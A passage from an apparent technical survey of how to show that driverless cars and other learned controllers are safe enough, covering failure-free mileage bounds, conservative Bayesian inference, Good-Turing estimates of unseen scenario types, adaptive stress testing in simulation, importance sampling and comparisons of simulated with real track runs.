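In a 2011 retrospective, Littlewood and Strigini wrote that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, and that confidence now depended more on whether one could trust the test equipment and the oracle (the means of judging whether each test passed). Zhao and colleagues (2025) suggest checking a simulator's failure rate against a sample of real driving. In their illustration, 17 of 500 road scenarios and 45 of 2,000 simulated ones end in a near miss. They calculate an 83% chance that the two failure rates are within two percentage points of each other, below the 95% they require. They also note that when failures are rare, a small road sample will usually contain none. If neither the road sample nor the simulation contains a failure, the observed rates match exactly,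 but 500 road scenarios without a failure only show that the failure probability is below 0.6%.

Littlewood and Strigini argued in 1993 that an observer with no prior opinion who has watched a system run for t₀ hours without a failure should give a probability of t₀/(t₀ + t) to another t hours without one. After 1,000 failure-free hours, the next 100 have a 91% chance of being failure-free, the next 1,000 a 50% chance and the next 10,000 a 9% chance. For even odds of 10⁹ more failure-free hours, the observer would first have to watch 10⁹ of them. Prior knowledge can justify more confidence, but nearly all the confidence in such long periods has to come from that knowledge. Someone who tests for 10³ hours and wants to conclude that the median time to failure is 10⁶ hours essentially has to believe it before the test starts.

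Reliability growth during testing and a development method's track record are both weak evidence that a system will rarely fail. In the test records of one command and control system, total test time grew twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures show up first, so each later repair tends to remove a rarer fault and improve reliability less. If a development method succeeded in all of its first ten projects, an observer with no prior opinion should still give it a 1 in 12 chance of failing in the eleventh.

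A system may meet its target even though nobody can show in advance that it will. Littlewood and Strigini deny having set any universal numerical limit, such as 10⁻⁴ failures per demand, although later authors often attribute one to them. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing at its top integrity level but also notes that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

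### 275 million miles

Fatal road accidents are far more common than the failures airliner makers worry about, so demonstrating an acceptable rate takes less testing for cars. In 2013 the United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) asked how far driverless cars would have to travel without a death to demonstrate a rate no higher than that. Setting 3/n equal to 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ gives n = 275 million miles. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles an hour around the clock would take about 12.5 years to drive that far.

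A car exactly as safe as human drivers has only a 5% chance of passing this test, which requires driving 275 million miles without a death. It would have to be about 13 times safer to have an 80% chance. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles and 96 deaths. The same test for injuries requires far fewer miles. Human drivers have 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without an injury are enough.

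Driverless Future, a commentary site, objects that the calculation should count fatal crashes rather than deaths, since one crash can kill several people. By its figures, this would raise the required mileage to about 300 million, which hardly changes the conclusion. In a mailing-list post, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Ladkin (2025) regrets that Kalra and Paddock mention neither of the two 1993 papers. He also quotes Philip Koopman, a driverless-car safety engineer, who calls their paper dated because later work has explored the limits of such calculations.

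A large fleet makes the mileage easier to reach. Two thousand cars driven around the clock would cover 275 million miles in less than eight months, but the result would apply only if the software did not change during that time.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Kalra and Paddock's calculation ignores what was known about the car before the road test. Bayesian inference uses that knowledge, but it normally requires a prior probability for every possible failure rate, and nobody has grounds to specify them all. When a test produces no failures, the conclusion can depend heavily on the probabilities chosen without evidence.

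Lorenzo Strigini, Peter Bishop, Andrey Povyakalo, Xingyu Zhao and others have developed conservative Bayesian inference, which doesn't require a full prior distribution. The assessor states a partial belief, such as "I am 90% confident that the rate is below ε", and a lower limit on the rate that no vehicle can beat because, for example, tyres burst. Many prior distributions fit these statements, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable answer.

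For a test without deaths, the worst prior puts the 90% exactly at ε and the remaining 10% at the rate p that the assessor wants to rule out (strictly, just above it). The odds of the good case against the bad one are then 9 to 1 before the test, and 95% confidence requires 19 to 1. Since n clean miles multiply the odds by about exp[(p − ε)n], the required mileage is

n = ln(19/9)/(p − ε).

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) sets p to the human death rate and ε to a hundredth of it. The required distance is then 69 million miles, a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's figure. An assessor who is only 10% confident needs 476 million miles.

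The saving of about 200 million miles comes entirely from a very strong prior belief, 90% confidence that a car is a hundred times safer than human drivers. Zhao, Salako and colleagues suggest basing this belief on simulation and on simple safety subsystems with no learned parts, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop. A stress-test programme could therefore contribute to the prior. But putting a number on that contribution requires a record of how often systems that passed such programmes turned out to be that safe. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 2011 that the failure to document how well methods of building and validating software had worked was an important missed opportunity.

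With this method, failure-free driving can never support a claim better than ε, however long it lasts. If 43 people have died, supporting a claim that the system is 20% safer than human drivers takes 79 billion miles, compared with 5 billion by Kalra and Paddock's method.

The assessor handles a change of operational profile by adding a second belief, the confidence φ that the new city is no more dangerous for the car than the old one. Suppose the car has driven 69 million clean miles in the first city, just enough to support the claim there. If φ is 100%, the car needs no additional miles in the second city. If φ is 99%, it needs about 19 million, and if φ is 80%, about 170 million.

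The last figure is larger than the 69 million needed to start from nothing because the assessor's 90% confidence in the engineering target applied to the first city. For the second city, the assessor believes only that the car is probably no worse there. The least favourable prior assigns the remaining 20% probability to the car being excellent in the first city and too dangerous in the second, and miles driven in the first city are not evidence against that possibility.

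Poor records can lead even a cautious assessor to a dangerously optimistic conclusion. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) shows this for a monitor that either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. The problem may arise if the log counts the monitor's errors without separating missed dangers from needless interventions. Recording the two separately takes work, because once the car has braked, nobody can observe whether it needed to, and someone has to reconstruct what would have happened if it hadn't.

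### Types that nobody has listed

Nobody can write a test for a condition that nobody has thought of, but it is possible to estimate how often such conditions will turn up. The Good-Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, uses the number of types seen exactly once. If type i makes up a fraction qᵢ of all unusual events, the chance of seeing it exactly once in n events is n qᵢ(1 − qᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹. Summing over all types, listed or not, gives the expected number of types seen once, N₁. Dividing by n gives

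N₁/n = Σ qᵢ(1 − qᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹,

which is the probability that an event belongs to a type that does not appear among n − 1 others. For large n, this is practically the chance that the next event is of a new type.

If a fleet has logged 10,000 unusual events, including 300 types seen exactly once, the probability that the next event is of a new type is about 3%. At one unusual event every 1,000 miles, the fleet would meet 30 new types per million miles, as in the invented table, or one every 33,000 miles. If the car is to match the human death rate, at most one in about 2,750 of these first encounters can end in a death, even if the car causes no other deaths.

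The estimate depends on how finely the analysts divide events into types. If they split "dark junction" by weather and time of day, more types will appear exactly once and the 3% will rise. The estimate also assumes that events are independent, as the 3/n rule does. It covers only f_new, the frequency. For p_new, the chance of failure, the closest available evidence is probably how the system performed when it first encountered each type now on the list, provided the developers kept those records.

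Koopman's *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018) explains why developers may never run out of unlisted types of surprise. The distribution of surprises has a heavy tail if a large share of them belongs to types that are each very rare. In that case, developers who drive until something fails, fix it and resume driving will keep meeting new types, and each fix will remove almost none of the risk.

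An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Two fleets meet surprises equally often, but the first fleet's surprises come from 100 equally common types and the second's from 100,000. Each fleet's developers perfectly fix every type that appears in the first 1,000 surprises. The chance that the next surprise is of an unfixed type is then about 0.004% in the first fleet and 99% in the second. Koopman's argument holds only if the tail is heavy, and developers can check this by counting the types that have appeared exactly once. The first fleet's log would contain almost none, and the second's about 990.

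### After an update or retraining

Strictly, a 3/n bound applies to one version of the software, and n returns to zero when the version changes. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out in 1993 that a bad repair can do unlimited damage to reliability. Testers can be confident that the software is even as good as it was before the last failure only if they are confident that the repair introduced no new fault. The only way Littlewood and Strigini saw to gain that confidence was to run the software for a long time after the repair.

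This is a problem for fleets that update their software often. If the 2,000 cars get new software every month, they drive about 36 million miles on each version. Even with no deaths, the upper limit on that version's death rate is 8.2 per 100 million miles, more than seven times the human rate.

Using evidence from the old version requires an argument that the new one is no worse. Zhao and colleagues (2020) treat a change of version the same way as a move to another city, so the same figures apply at each level of confidence. For conventional software, an engineer can sometimes support confidence that the new version is no worse by showing that a change affects only one module. But retraining can shift any of a network's weights, and behaviour may change in scenarios unrelated to the reason for retraining.

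Test drivers take over from driverless cars less and less often as the technology matures, but Zhao, Salako and colleagues warn against using this trend to judge safety. The trend doesn't show that every update was an improvement. If the latest version is worse, a forecast based on earlier versions won't show this until the latest version fails.

After an update, most of the frequencies fᵢ stay the same. Traffic signals, for example, go dark as often as before. Testers do need to measure the fractions pᵢ again, which is practical for stress scenarios because they can rerun a simulated suite overnight. But if the developers added the failed scenarios to the training data, passing them afterwards shows only that the system has learned those cases. To estimate pᵢ for the new version, testers need new scenarios of the same type that were not used in its training.

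### Finding faults and estimating rates

Test engineers may object that stress tests are meant to find faults that can then be fixed, and that nobody should expect a failure rate from them. Littlewood and Strigini took a similar view in 1993, describing software stress testing as at best more a debugging aid than a means of evaluation.

The objection is right about rates, but that doesn't make stress tests the best way to find the faults that matter. Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared stress scenarios with randomly sampled driving in a simple model and found that either can do better. The invented faults below show how. The random programme draws 10,000 scenarios from the operational profile, and the stress suite runs 100 scenarios of each of 100 types.

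| Invented fault | Chance that random driving finds it | Chance that the stress suite finds it | Field failures per million scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causes failure in 10% of outages, which are 1 in 10,000 scenarios | 9.5% | over 99.9% | 10 |
| Causes failure in 0.1% of lane changes, which are half of all scenarios | 99.3% | 9.5% | 500 |

The stress suite almost certainly finds the outage fault and will probably miss the lane-change fault, which causes fifty times as many failures. (An outage failure could be much worse than a bad lane change, which would justify some of the imbalance.)

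An old study by Edward Adams at IBM found that a large share of the faults in the company's big systems would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation. Littlewood and Strigini put the share at about a third, and Zhao and colleagues put it at over 60%. If a test suite finds only faults like these, fixing them will hardly improve the system's reliability in the field, even if there are many.

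Despite the objection, one failure on real hardware proves that a fault exists, and rerunning the scenario shows whether the repair works in that scenario. If testers sample scenarios of a given type roughly as they occur in service, and keep them out of the training data, they can apply the 3/n bound and compare two controllers for that type.

Scenario tests alone cannot support a claim about the overall field failure rate, because that rate also depends on how often each scenario type occurs and on failures in types not on the list. In the invented table at the start, a car that never failed at a dark junction or with conflicting sensors would still have 0.70 failures per million miles, down from 0.82.

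## Searching for rare failures in simulation

A single scenario type contains far more concrete scenarios than anyone can run. Koren and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing*, simulated a car approaching a pedestrian crossing. At each of up to 50 time steps, six numbers set how the pedestrian moves and how far off the car's sensor readings are, so one run takes up to 300 numbers. If each number had only two possible values, 300 of them would still allow about 2 × 10⁹⁰ different runs. Testers therefore use search algorithms that learn from each run which scenarios to try next. These algorithms can find a failure in hours, but the share of their runs that fail is not an estimate of the field failure rate.

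### Adaptive stress testing

In adaptive stress testing, a second learning program, the solver, chooses the disturbances that the system under test has to cope with. At the pedestrian crossing, a search goes like this:

1. The simulator puts the car and the pedestrian at their starting positions.
2. The solver picks a disturbance, such as a change in the pedestrian's speed combined with an error in the car's sensor reading.
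3. The simulator applies the disturbance, the car responds, and time moves on by one step.
4. The simulator returns the probability of that disturbance and whether the car has hit the pedestrian.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until there is a collision or time runs out. The solver then adjusts its choices and starts again.

Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, write the goal as

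maximise P(s₀, a₀, …, sₜ, aₜ) subject to sₜ ∈ E,

where sᵢ is the state of the simulation at step i, aᵢ is the disturbance chosen at that step, and E is the set of states that count as failures. In words, the solver looks for the most probable sequence of disturbances that ends in a failure.

The solver learns from a score that adds the logarithm of the disturbance's probability at each step, so an unusual disturbance lowers the score more than an ordinary one. Because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, the total tracks the probability of the whole run. A run that ends without a failure also gets a penalty large enough to put its score below that of every run that ends in one. The solver first learns to cause failures, then to cause them with more probable disturbances. Testers can make the penalty grow with the final distance between car and pedestrian, which helps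 the solver find its first collisions sooner.

The simulator needs functions to reset it to a starting state, to advance it by a step and return the two values in step 4, and to report whether the run is over. The solver doesn't need access to the simulator's internal workings, but it must control every source of randomness so that the same disturbances always produce the same run. The simulator for ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of an impending collision, had too many random parts to control one by one, so the solver picked the seeds of the random-number generators instead. It found a variety of near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft pass within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other.

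The car at the crossing follows a modified version of a standard car-following formula, so it is not a learned control system. Koren and colleagues do give one example with a learned controller, a neural network that balances a pole on a moving cart.

### The assumed disturbances

The tester supplies the model of disturbances that determines the probabilities in the score. In an invented example, the car hits the pedestrian if either the pedestrian swerves by three standard deviations or the sensor is off by 40 cm. If the tester assumes that sensor errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 cm, a 40 cm error is four standard deviations, and the swerve is about 33 times more probable. The solver should then return the swerve. If the real standard deviation is 20 cm, the sensor error is about 12 times more probable than the swerve, and the developers have been working on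 the less likely failure.

Koren and Kochenderfer score disturbances by Mahalanobis distance rather than by probability. This distance measures how many standard deviations a disturbance lies from the expected one when several quantities vary together. One error of four standard deviations receives the same penalty as four errors of one standard deviation each. Under a normal distribution, the four small errors are about 400 times more probable, so the run with the best score may not be the most probable one.

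Persistent errors cause more trouble. A cooling-plant thermometer that reads 2°F low for six hours gives 72 wrong readings at five-minute intervals. If the model draws each reading's error independently, with a standard deviation of 1°F, this run is about 3 × 10⁻⁶³ times as probable as one with no errors, so the solver would return almost any other failure instead. In a real plant, a single drifting sensor produces all 72 errors, and the invented plant with 20 thermometers would have two such drifts a year. Testers can model the start of a drift as one disturbance with its own probability, but only if they anticipate that kind of failure.

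Koren and colleagues note that no failure can be more probable than the most probable one. The total probability of failure can still be much higher, because there may be a million other failures that are each only slightly less probable. They also warn that the solver can settle on a failure that is more probable than similar ones but not the most probable overall.

### Cheap simulators first

Detailed simulators run slowly, and a solver may need thousands of attempts to find a failure. Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021), in *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, first search for failures in a crude simulator. They take a failing run from it, start the detailed simulator ten steps before the end of that run, and let the solver learn to cause a failure from there. When it succeeds, they move the starting point four steps earlier, and they repeat this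 until the solver can produce a failure from the beginning. If it finds no failure from five starting points in a row, they discard the run as an artefact of the crude simulator.

| What the crude simulator simplified | Detailed steps, direct search | Detailed steps, after a crude search | Crude steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time steps of 0.5 s instead of 0.1 s | 44,800 | 19,760 | 25,600 |
| Values rounded to one decimal | 46,800 | 13,320 | 57,200 |
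| No tracking of the pedestrian | 44,800 | 18,600 | 112,000 |
| No laser-based perception | 135,000 | 6,330 | 100,000 |

In three of the four cases the total number of steps went up, so the method saves time only if detailed steps are much slower than less detailed ones. That is true in DriveSim, Nvidia's simulator, where finding a failure took 4,060 detailed steps and ten hours, or about nine seconds a step. At that speed, a direct search of 45,000 steps would take more than four days. Even in DriveSim, the simple formula still controlled the car.

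Koren and colleagues concede that some failures in the detailed simulator may have no close counterpart in the crude one, and that starting from crude failures could make such failures harder to find. They therefore reject the method for estimating the total probability of failure. All five case studies ended in a failure in the detailed simulator, so they don't test how well the rule for discarding artefacts works.

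Testers can also save runs by choosing better starting conditions. Many searches follow the controller's reward, assuming that a low reward means a failure is near. In *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026) argue that a well-trained controller earns a high reward almost everywhere. In the pole-balancing task, every successful run earns the same reward. Their method starts with conditions that make the task obviously harder, such as bigger obstacles for a walking robot, and spreads the remaining tests evenly, because a controller can pass a hard case and fail an easier one. They report less than half the testing effort of random testing, a useful saving, but finding a failure that occurs once in a million runs would still take a great many runs.

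### Collisions that no car could avoid

A solver that gets credit for every collision may learn to swerve into the tested car from the next lane. Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues (2026), in *Dynasto*, therefore give credit only for collisions that the tested car had a fair chance of avoiding. In their simulator, a learned adversary shares a two-lane road with the tested car. They discard a crash if the adversary cut in or braked at less than a safe distance, or accelerated into the back of the car. For two cars in the same lane, the safe distance is

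d = (v_f² − v_l²)/(2b) + v_f τ + 5 metres,

where v_f and v_l are the speeds of the following and leading car, b is a braking deceleration of 5 m/s², and τ is a reaction time of 0.2 seconds.

With both cars at 25 m/s (90 km/h), the safe distance is 10 metres, which most drivers would call tailgating. With a reaction time of one second it would be 30 metres, and the rules would exclude some crashes that they now include. The rules also exclude crashes that happen in service, because human drivers cut in too close, and a fleet operator needs to know how the car copes with that, whoever is to blame.

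After training the adversary, Humeniuk and colleagues replayed its manoeuvres from other starting positions and speeds. Within a budget of 4,000 runs, this found 60 to 70% more valid failures than the adversary alone. The roughly 200 distinct failures of each controller fell into about 12 patterns, such as not braking for a slowing car ahead or changing lanes into a neighbour. The number of patterns is probably a better estimate of the number of faults than the number of failures is, since a longer search will keep finding variants of the same mistake. The set-up was simple, with two small learned controllers, a two-dimensional simulator and only one other vehicle.

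### The same roads in three simulators

Even when a test scenario is fair, the simulator may have caused the failure. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco, 2025) tested three lane-keeping neural networks in three simulators, BeamNG, Udacity and Donkey. A search algorithm looked for difficult road shapes, and a run counted as a failure if the car strayed more than 2.2 metres from the centre of its lane. After a search in one simulator, the researchers took a selection of the failing roads and ran each one five times in each of the other two.

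On average, 47% of the failures recurred in all ten reruns. On the other roads, the car passed at least once. On one 70-metre road with three bends, for example, the same network stayed in its lane in Udacity but left it in Donkey and BeamNG. Sorokin and colleagues suspect that differences between the simulated vehicles are the cause, since the Udacity car steers less sharply than the other two.

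All three networks had earlier driven 16 ordinary roads ten times in every simulator without a failure, so the simulators gave the same result on easy roads. A classifier trained to predict disagreements placed most of them on the border between roads the car could manage and roads it couldn't. A search for failures runs many of its tests near that border. Good agreement on routine scenarios is therefore weak evidence that a simulator is accurate enough for stress tests.

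Sorokin and colleagues then searched in two simulators at once, kept the roads on which the car failed in both, and tested those roads in the third simulator. On average, 70% of the failures recurred there. With BeamNG and Donkey as the pair, 98 or 99% recurred for two of the networks but only 26% for the other, so testers can't assume that a pair of simulators validated on one controller will be reliable for another.

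A failure that occurs in all three simulators may still not occur on a real road, and the study did not test a physical car. Udacity and Donkey run on the same game engine and both treat the car as a rigid body, so they could share errors, as Knight and Leveson's separately written programs did. The confirmation runs covered only failures, so the study did not measure how often the car passes a road in the simulator but fails it in reality, which is the more dangerous mistake.

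### Weighting results back to real frequencies

To get a failure rate from a deliberately unrepresentative set of runs, testers can use importance sampling. The estimate from n runs is

(1/n) Σ Fᵢ × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ),

where Fᵢ is 1 if run i fails and 0 if it doesn't, p(x) is how often scenario x occurs in the field, and q(x) is how often the testers run it. On average over many test programmes, the q's cancel and the estimate equals the true rate, Σ p(x)F(x). The testers must give every scenario that can fail some chance of being run.

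Suppose a condition has a real frequency of 10⁻⁶ and the testers sample it at 10⁻². In 10,000 runs the condition occurs 100 times, and the system fails in 30 of them. Each failure gets the weight 10⁻⁶/10⁻² = 10⁻⁴, so the estimated failure rate per run is 30 × 10⁻⁴/10,000 = 3 × 10⁻⁷. At the real frequency, the testers would need about 100 million runs to see 30 failures.

If the true frequency is 10⁻⁵, the correct answer is 3 × 10⁻⁶ and the estimate is ten times too low. A million runs, with about 3,000 failures, would reduce the statistical error from about 18% to about 2%, but the estimate would still be too low by the same factor.

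The other 9,900 runs took place in ordinary conditions. If none of them failed, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of about 3 × 10⁻⁴ on the failure probability there, a thousand times the 3 × 10⁻⁷ estimated for the rare condition. That estimate is therefore only the rare condition's contribution to the overall failure rate, and it leaves out any scenario types that nobody has listed.

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) combined importance sampling with learned adversaries. They trained simulated drivers around the tested car to make dangerous manoeuvres at selected moments, then weighted the results back to the frequencies in recorded driving. The weighted result is unbiased only if the model of ordinary driving is right. They removed uneventful moments, which make up almost all ordinary driving, from the training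 data and joined up the critical ones. They report evaluations 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than with ordinary traffic. They ran some of the tests on a highway track and an urban track, using a real car surrounded by simulated vehicles. The car's steering and braking were physical, but its sensors had no real vehicles to detect.

Testers who want to run dangerous scenarios more often also have to know which ones are dangerous. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation*, train a neural network to predict failures from tests of a similar controller, then correct it with results from the controller under test. In one setting, they draw 20% of the scenarios from the natural distribution and 80% from those that the predictor flags. If it flags 1% of natural scenarios, a flagged run gets a weight of about 0.012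 and any other run a weight of 5. One failure outside the flagged set then counts as much as 400 inside it, so with a poor predictor a single result could change an estimated failure rate drastically. (Yang and colleagues use such weights to train the predictor, not to report a rate.)

Yang and colleagues tried the method on three simulated tasks and measured average precision, which scores how well the predictor ranks failures above passes and has a maximum of 1. After 150,000 tests, it had risen from 0.08 to 0.16 on the first task, from 0.12 to 0.59 on the second and from 0.18 to 0.27 on the third. A second version, which mixes three predictors, reached 0.15, 0.54 and 0.22 after only 10,000 tests. But they had trained one of those predictors on the controller under test, which a tester facing a new controller couldn't do. They concede that nobody can access the natural distribution directly.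 They estimate it from the test data of the similar controllers, so an error in those data carries over into the weights.

### From 90% to 16.9%

*Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi, 2026) tested a learned controller for the J-turn, in which a reversing car spins through 180 degrees and drives on forwards. The controller's developers had reported 90.11% success, but only in tests on dry asphalt from one starting condition. The new test used 1,152 simulated trials, one for every combination of four kinds of weather, four waiting times before the start, four reversing speeds, three angles at which the controller ends the spin, two times of day and three follow-up periods.

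The car turned to within 10 degrees of the target in 215 trials (18.7%). In 20 of these it was still rotating or sliding when the manoeuvre ended, so 195 trials (16.9%) were acceptable.

The drop is real, but the 16.9% acceptance rate does not estimate how often the controller would succeed in the field. The grid gives every combination equal weight, so rain makes up a quarter of the trials whatever the local climate. The grid also varies two of the controller's own settings, the reversing speed and the final angle, and six of their twelve combinations never produced an acceptable turn. No trial succeeded when the manoeuvre began half a second after the simulator had placed the car on the road, most likely because the suspension was still settling after the drop, which a real car would not experience. Excluding those starts and those six combinations leaves the same 195 successes in 432 trials,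 an acceptance rate of 45%.

The choice of pass criterion also mattered. The test software's own score passed 156 trials, but only 80 of them met the stricter criterion. The score ranked one combination of settings best, at 54.2%, even though with those settings the car never completed the turn while the controller was active and only coasted round afterwards.

Chandra Shekar and colleagues also ran two J-turns with a real car, at about 6 m/s, in a region where the simulation predicted success. Both came within 10 degrees of the target. The comparison exposed a serious fault in the simulator, which had produced sideways accelerations of almost 5 g, more than any tyre can produce on asphalt. The simulated effect of a wet road is therefore doubtful. The car even did slightly better in simulated rain (22.6%) than in clear weather (20.1%).

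### Candidates for a physical test

Search algorithms find failures with little effort, and a reproducible failure means something is wrong with the controller, the simulator or the assumed disturbances. A second simulator and validity rules can eliminate some false alarms. To confirm that the controller is at fault, developers have to repeat the scenario with real hardware. Grouping the failures first makes that more practical, because a dozen patterns are much easier to stage on a test track than 200 separate failures.

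A search that finds no failures is harder to interpret. The 3/n rule doesn't apply, because the runs are neither independent nor representative. The solver may also have got stuck, or been unable to apply the disturbance that would have caused a failure. Scenarios that the controller passes in simulation need physical checks too. The two real J-turns were such a check, but two successes in two trials show only that the failure probability is below 78%, with 95% confidence.

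## The same scenarios run in simulation and on real machines

A paired experiment is more thorough than two real J-turns. Researchers run the same concrete scenarios in simulation and on hardware, repeat each one, and include some that the controller passed in simulation.

### A pedestrian who hesitates

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) ran the same scenarios in simulation and on a real Lincoln sedan. The car was driven by Apollo 3.5, Baidu's open-source driving software, which uses neural networks to detect obstacles. At a test site in Concord, California, the car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian steps into the road, stops partway and then walks on. Three numbers define each case: how long the pedestrian waits before setting off (7 to 15 seconds), how far they walk before hesitating (4 to 7 metres) and how long they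 hesitate (1 to 3 seconds). A run counts as unsafe if the centre of the car comes within 2.5 metres of the pedestrian. The front bumper is 2.1 metres from the centre, so a car approaching head-on can come as close as 40 centimetres to the pedestrian without the run counting as unsafe.

The team scanned the site to build a copy in a simulator, where they ran 1,294 randomly drawn cases. About 2% (roughly 26) were unsafe. They took seven cases to the track: two unsafe ones, three safe ones with unsafe neighbours (cases with similar values of the three numbers), and two safe ones with only safe neighbours. The pedestrian was a dummy on a motorised platform, which a team member started by hand when a countdown ran out.

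| Case | Closest distance in simulation (m) | Closest distance in each track run, in order (m) | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe 1 | 2.23 | 2.06, 2.24, 4.02, 6.19 | 2 of 4 |
| Unsafe 2 | 1.91 | 2.44, 3.24, 1.58, 2.24 | 3 of 4 |
| Borderline 1 | 4.05 | 7.20, 7.89 | 0 of 2 |
| Borderline 2 | 4.78 | 3.40, 8.01, 14.38, 8.05, 8.48 | 0 of 5 |
| Borderline 3 | 5.85 | 1.94, 6.36, 5.73 | 1 of 3 |
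| Safe 1 | 5.45 | 2.79, 8.50, 7.85 | 0 of 3 |
| Safe 2 | 5.95 | 6.36, 9.00 | 0 of 2 |

Of the 8 track runs of cases that were unsafe in simulation, 5 were also unsafe on the track, and in one of those the car hit the dummy. Of the 15 track runs of cases that were safe in simulation, 14 were also safe on the track. The exception was a very near miss in a case where the simulated car had stayed 5.85 metres away, the second-largest distance of the seven cases. Although that distance did not indicate a risk, the unsafe results in neighbouring cases did.

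Repeats of the same case differed widely. The first unsafe case produced a collision on one run and more than six metres of clearance on another. Run order also seems to have mattered, since in six of the seven cases the car came closest to the dummy on the run numbered first. If order made no difference, a pattern that strong would appear in about 0.6% of such experiments. Nobody set out to test for this, so it may still be chance, but the crew could well have become better at timing the dummy after the first attempt at each case.

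### What 5 of 8 and 14 of 15 are worth

The exact 95% confidence interval, the range of true rates that are plausible given the count, is 24% to 91% for 5 of 8 runs and 68% to 99.8% for 14 of 15. Even these intervals are too narrow, because they treat the 23 runs as independent draws from all possible cases, when the runs repeat seven cases that the researchers picked by hand. Both of the simulated failures taken to the track produced at least one unsafe run, and the interval for two out of two cases is 16% to 100%.

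Fremont and colleagues report the 5 of 8 as 62.5%. It would be easy to read this as the share of all simulated failures that are real, but the eight runs cover only two of the 26 or so failures. Both came from the main cluster of unsafe cases. The team left out other failures, with long delays before the pedestrian sets off, because the track equipment couldn't easily reproduce them. Suppose 18 of the 26 failures belong to the main cluster and 62.5% of those are real. The overall share could then be anything from 43%, if none of the other eight is real, to 74%, if all of them are. (The 18 is invented.)

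Even with 14 safe results out of 15, the simulation could have missed many unsafe cases, because about 1,268 cases passed in simulation. If one in 15 of those were unsafe on the track, there would be 85 unsafe cases among the passes, compared with about 16 among the failures, and the simulation would have caught only 16% of the unsafe cases. The real share of unsafe cases among the passes is probably much lower, since three of the five passing cases tested on the track came from near the failures. If the share were one in 150, the simulation would have caught about two-thirds of the unsafe cases.

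Testers would have to run a random sample of the cases that passed in simulation on the track to settle the question. By the 3/n rule, 300 safe runs in a row would put the upper limit on the share of unsafe cases at 1%. Setting up the hesitating pedestrian took eight people half a day, and they could do about 25 runs in another half-day, so 300 runs would take eight people 12 days. Even 1% of the passing cases would be 13 unsafe ones, almost as many as were correctly flagged in simulation.

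### Why the track runs differed

Fremont and colleagues replayed the recordings of the six unsafe track runs and offered hypotheses about what had gone wrong. In the collision, Apollo failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. In another run, it wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. In the other four, the planner kept switching between giving way and going first. These hypotheses include two different causes for each of the two unsafe cases. When a simulated failure recurs on the track, a developer therefore can't assume that the same fault caused both, and may fix the wrong one.

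Some of the variation came from the hand-started dummy. To remove it, the researchers simulated four track runs five more times each, using the actual timings from the track. They then compared the car's paths using the Skorokhod distance, which measures the largest deviation in position or timing and counts one second the same as one metre. The real and simulated paths were 5 to 11 apart, while the five simulations were 1.1 to 3.7 apart from each other. Averaged along the whole path, the real car differed from its simulations three to seven times as much as the simulations differed from each other. The simulator is deterministic, so the spread among simulations must have come from Apollo or its connection to the simulator.

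Fremont and colleagues list four possible sources for the rest of the gap:

- the starting position, because of GPS error;
- the motion of the car or dummy, because the simulator's physics is incomplete;
- the sensor data, because simulated LiDAR returns fewer points and a computer draws the camera images;
- the timing, because the software ran on a different computer in the car.

The simulated car also turned more sharply than the real one, perhaps because the simulator handled a slight uphill slope poorly.

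Whether the gap between simulated and real results is noise or bias matters for predicting failures. Repeated runs show how much the result varies when the dummy starts a little early or late. If the simulator always turns the car too sharply, a few measurements on the real car might be enough to correct the simulator.

### Correcting the simulation with a few hardware runs

Parashar, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *Failure Prediction from Limited Hardware Demonstrations*, tried that kind of correction on two machines. One was a robot arm that pushes a T-shaped block to a target, using a diffusion policy (a network that starts with random movements and removes the noise in steps). The other was a small racing car that follows a winding path using a conventional formula, so only the arm had a learned controller.

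For each machine, the researchers varied just two numbers. For the arm these were the coordinates of the block's starting position, and for the car the width of the path's curves and the speed. Their method has three steps:

1. Simulate 900 combinations of the two numbers at a range of noise levels, and mark the ones that fail.
2. Run a few combinations that passed on the real machine, and fit a Gaussian process to both sets of results. This is a statistical model that estimates the risk at untested points from the results nearby.
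3. Pick the next hardware run from the area that the model considers safe, far from earlier runs, then refit the model and repeat.

The arm took 20 hardware runs in all, and the car took 30. The researchers then tested the predictions on 20 new, randomly chosen hardware runs on each machine.

| Predictor | Real failures predicted correctly | Real successes predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Arm, simulation only | 11% | 91% |
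| Arm, simulation and 20 hardware runs | 89% | 82% |
| Car, simulation only | 36% | 100% |
| Car, simulation and 30 hardware runs | 100% | 100% |

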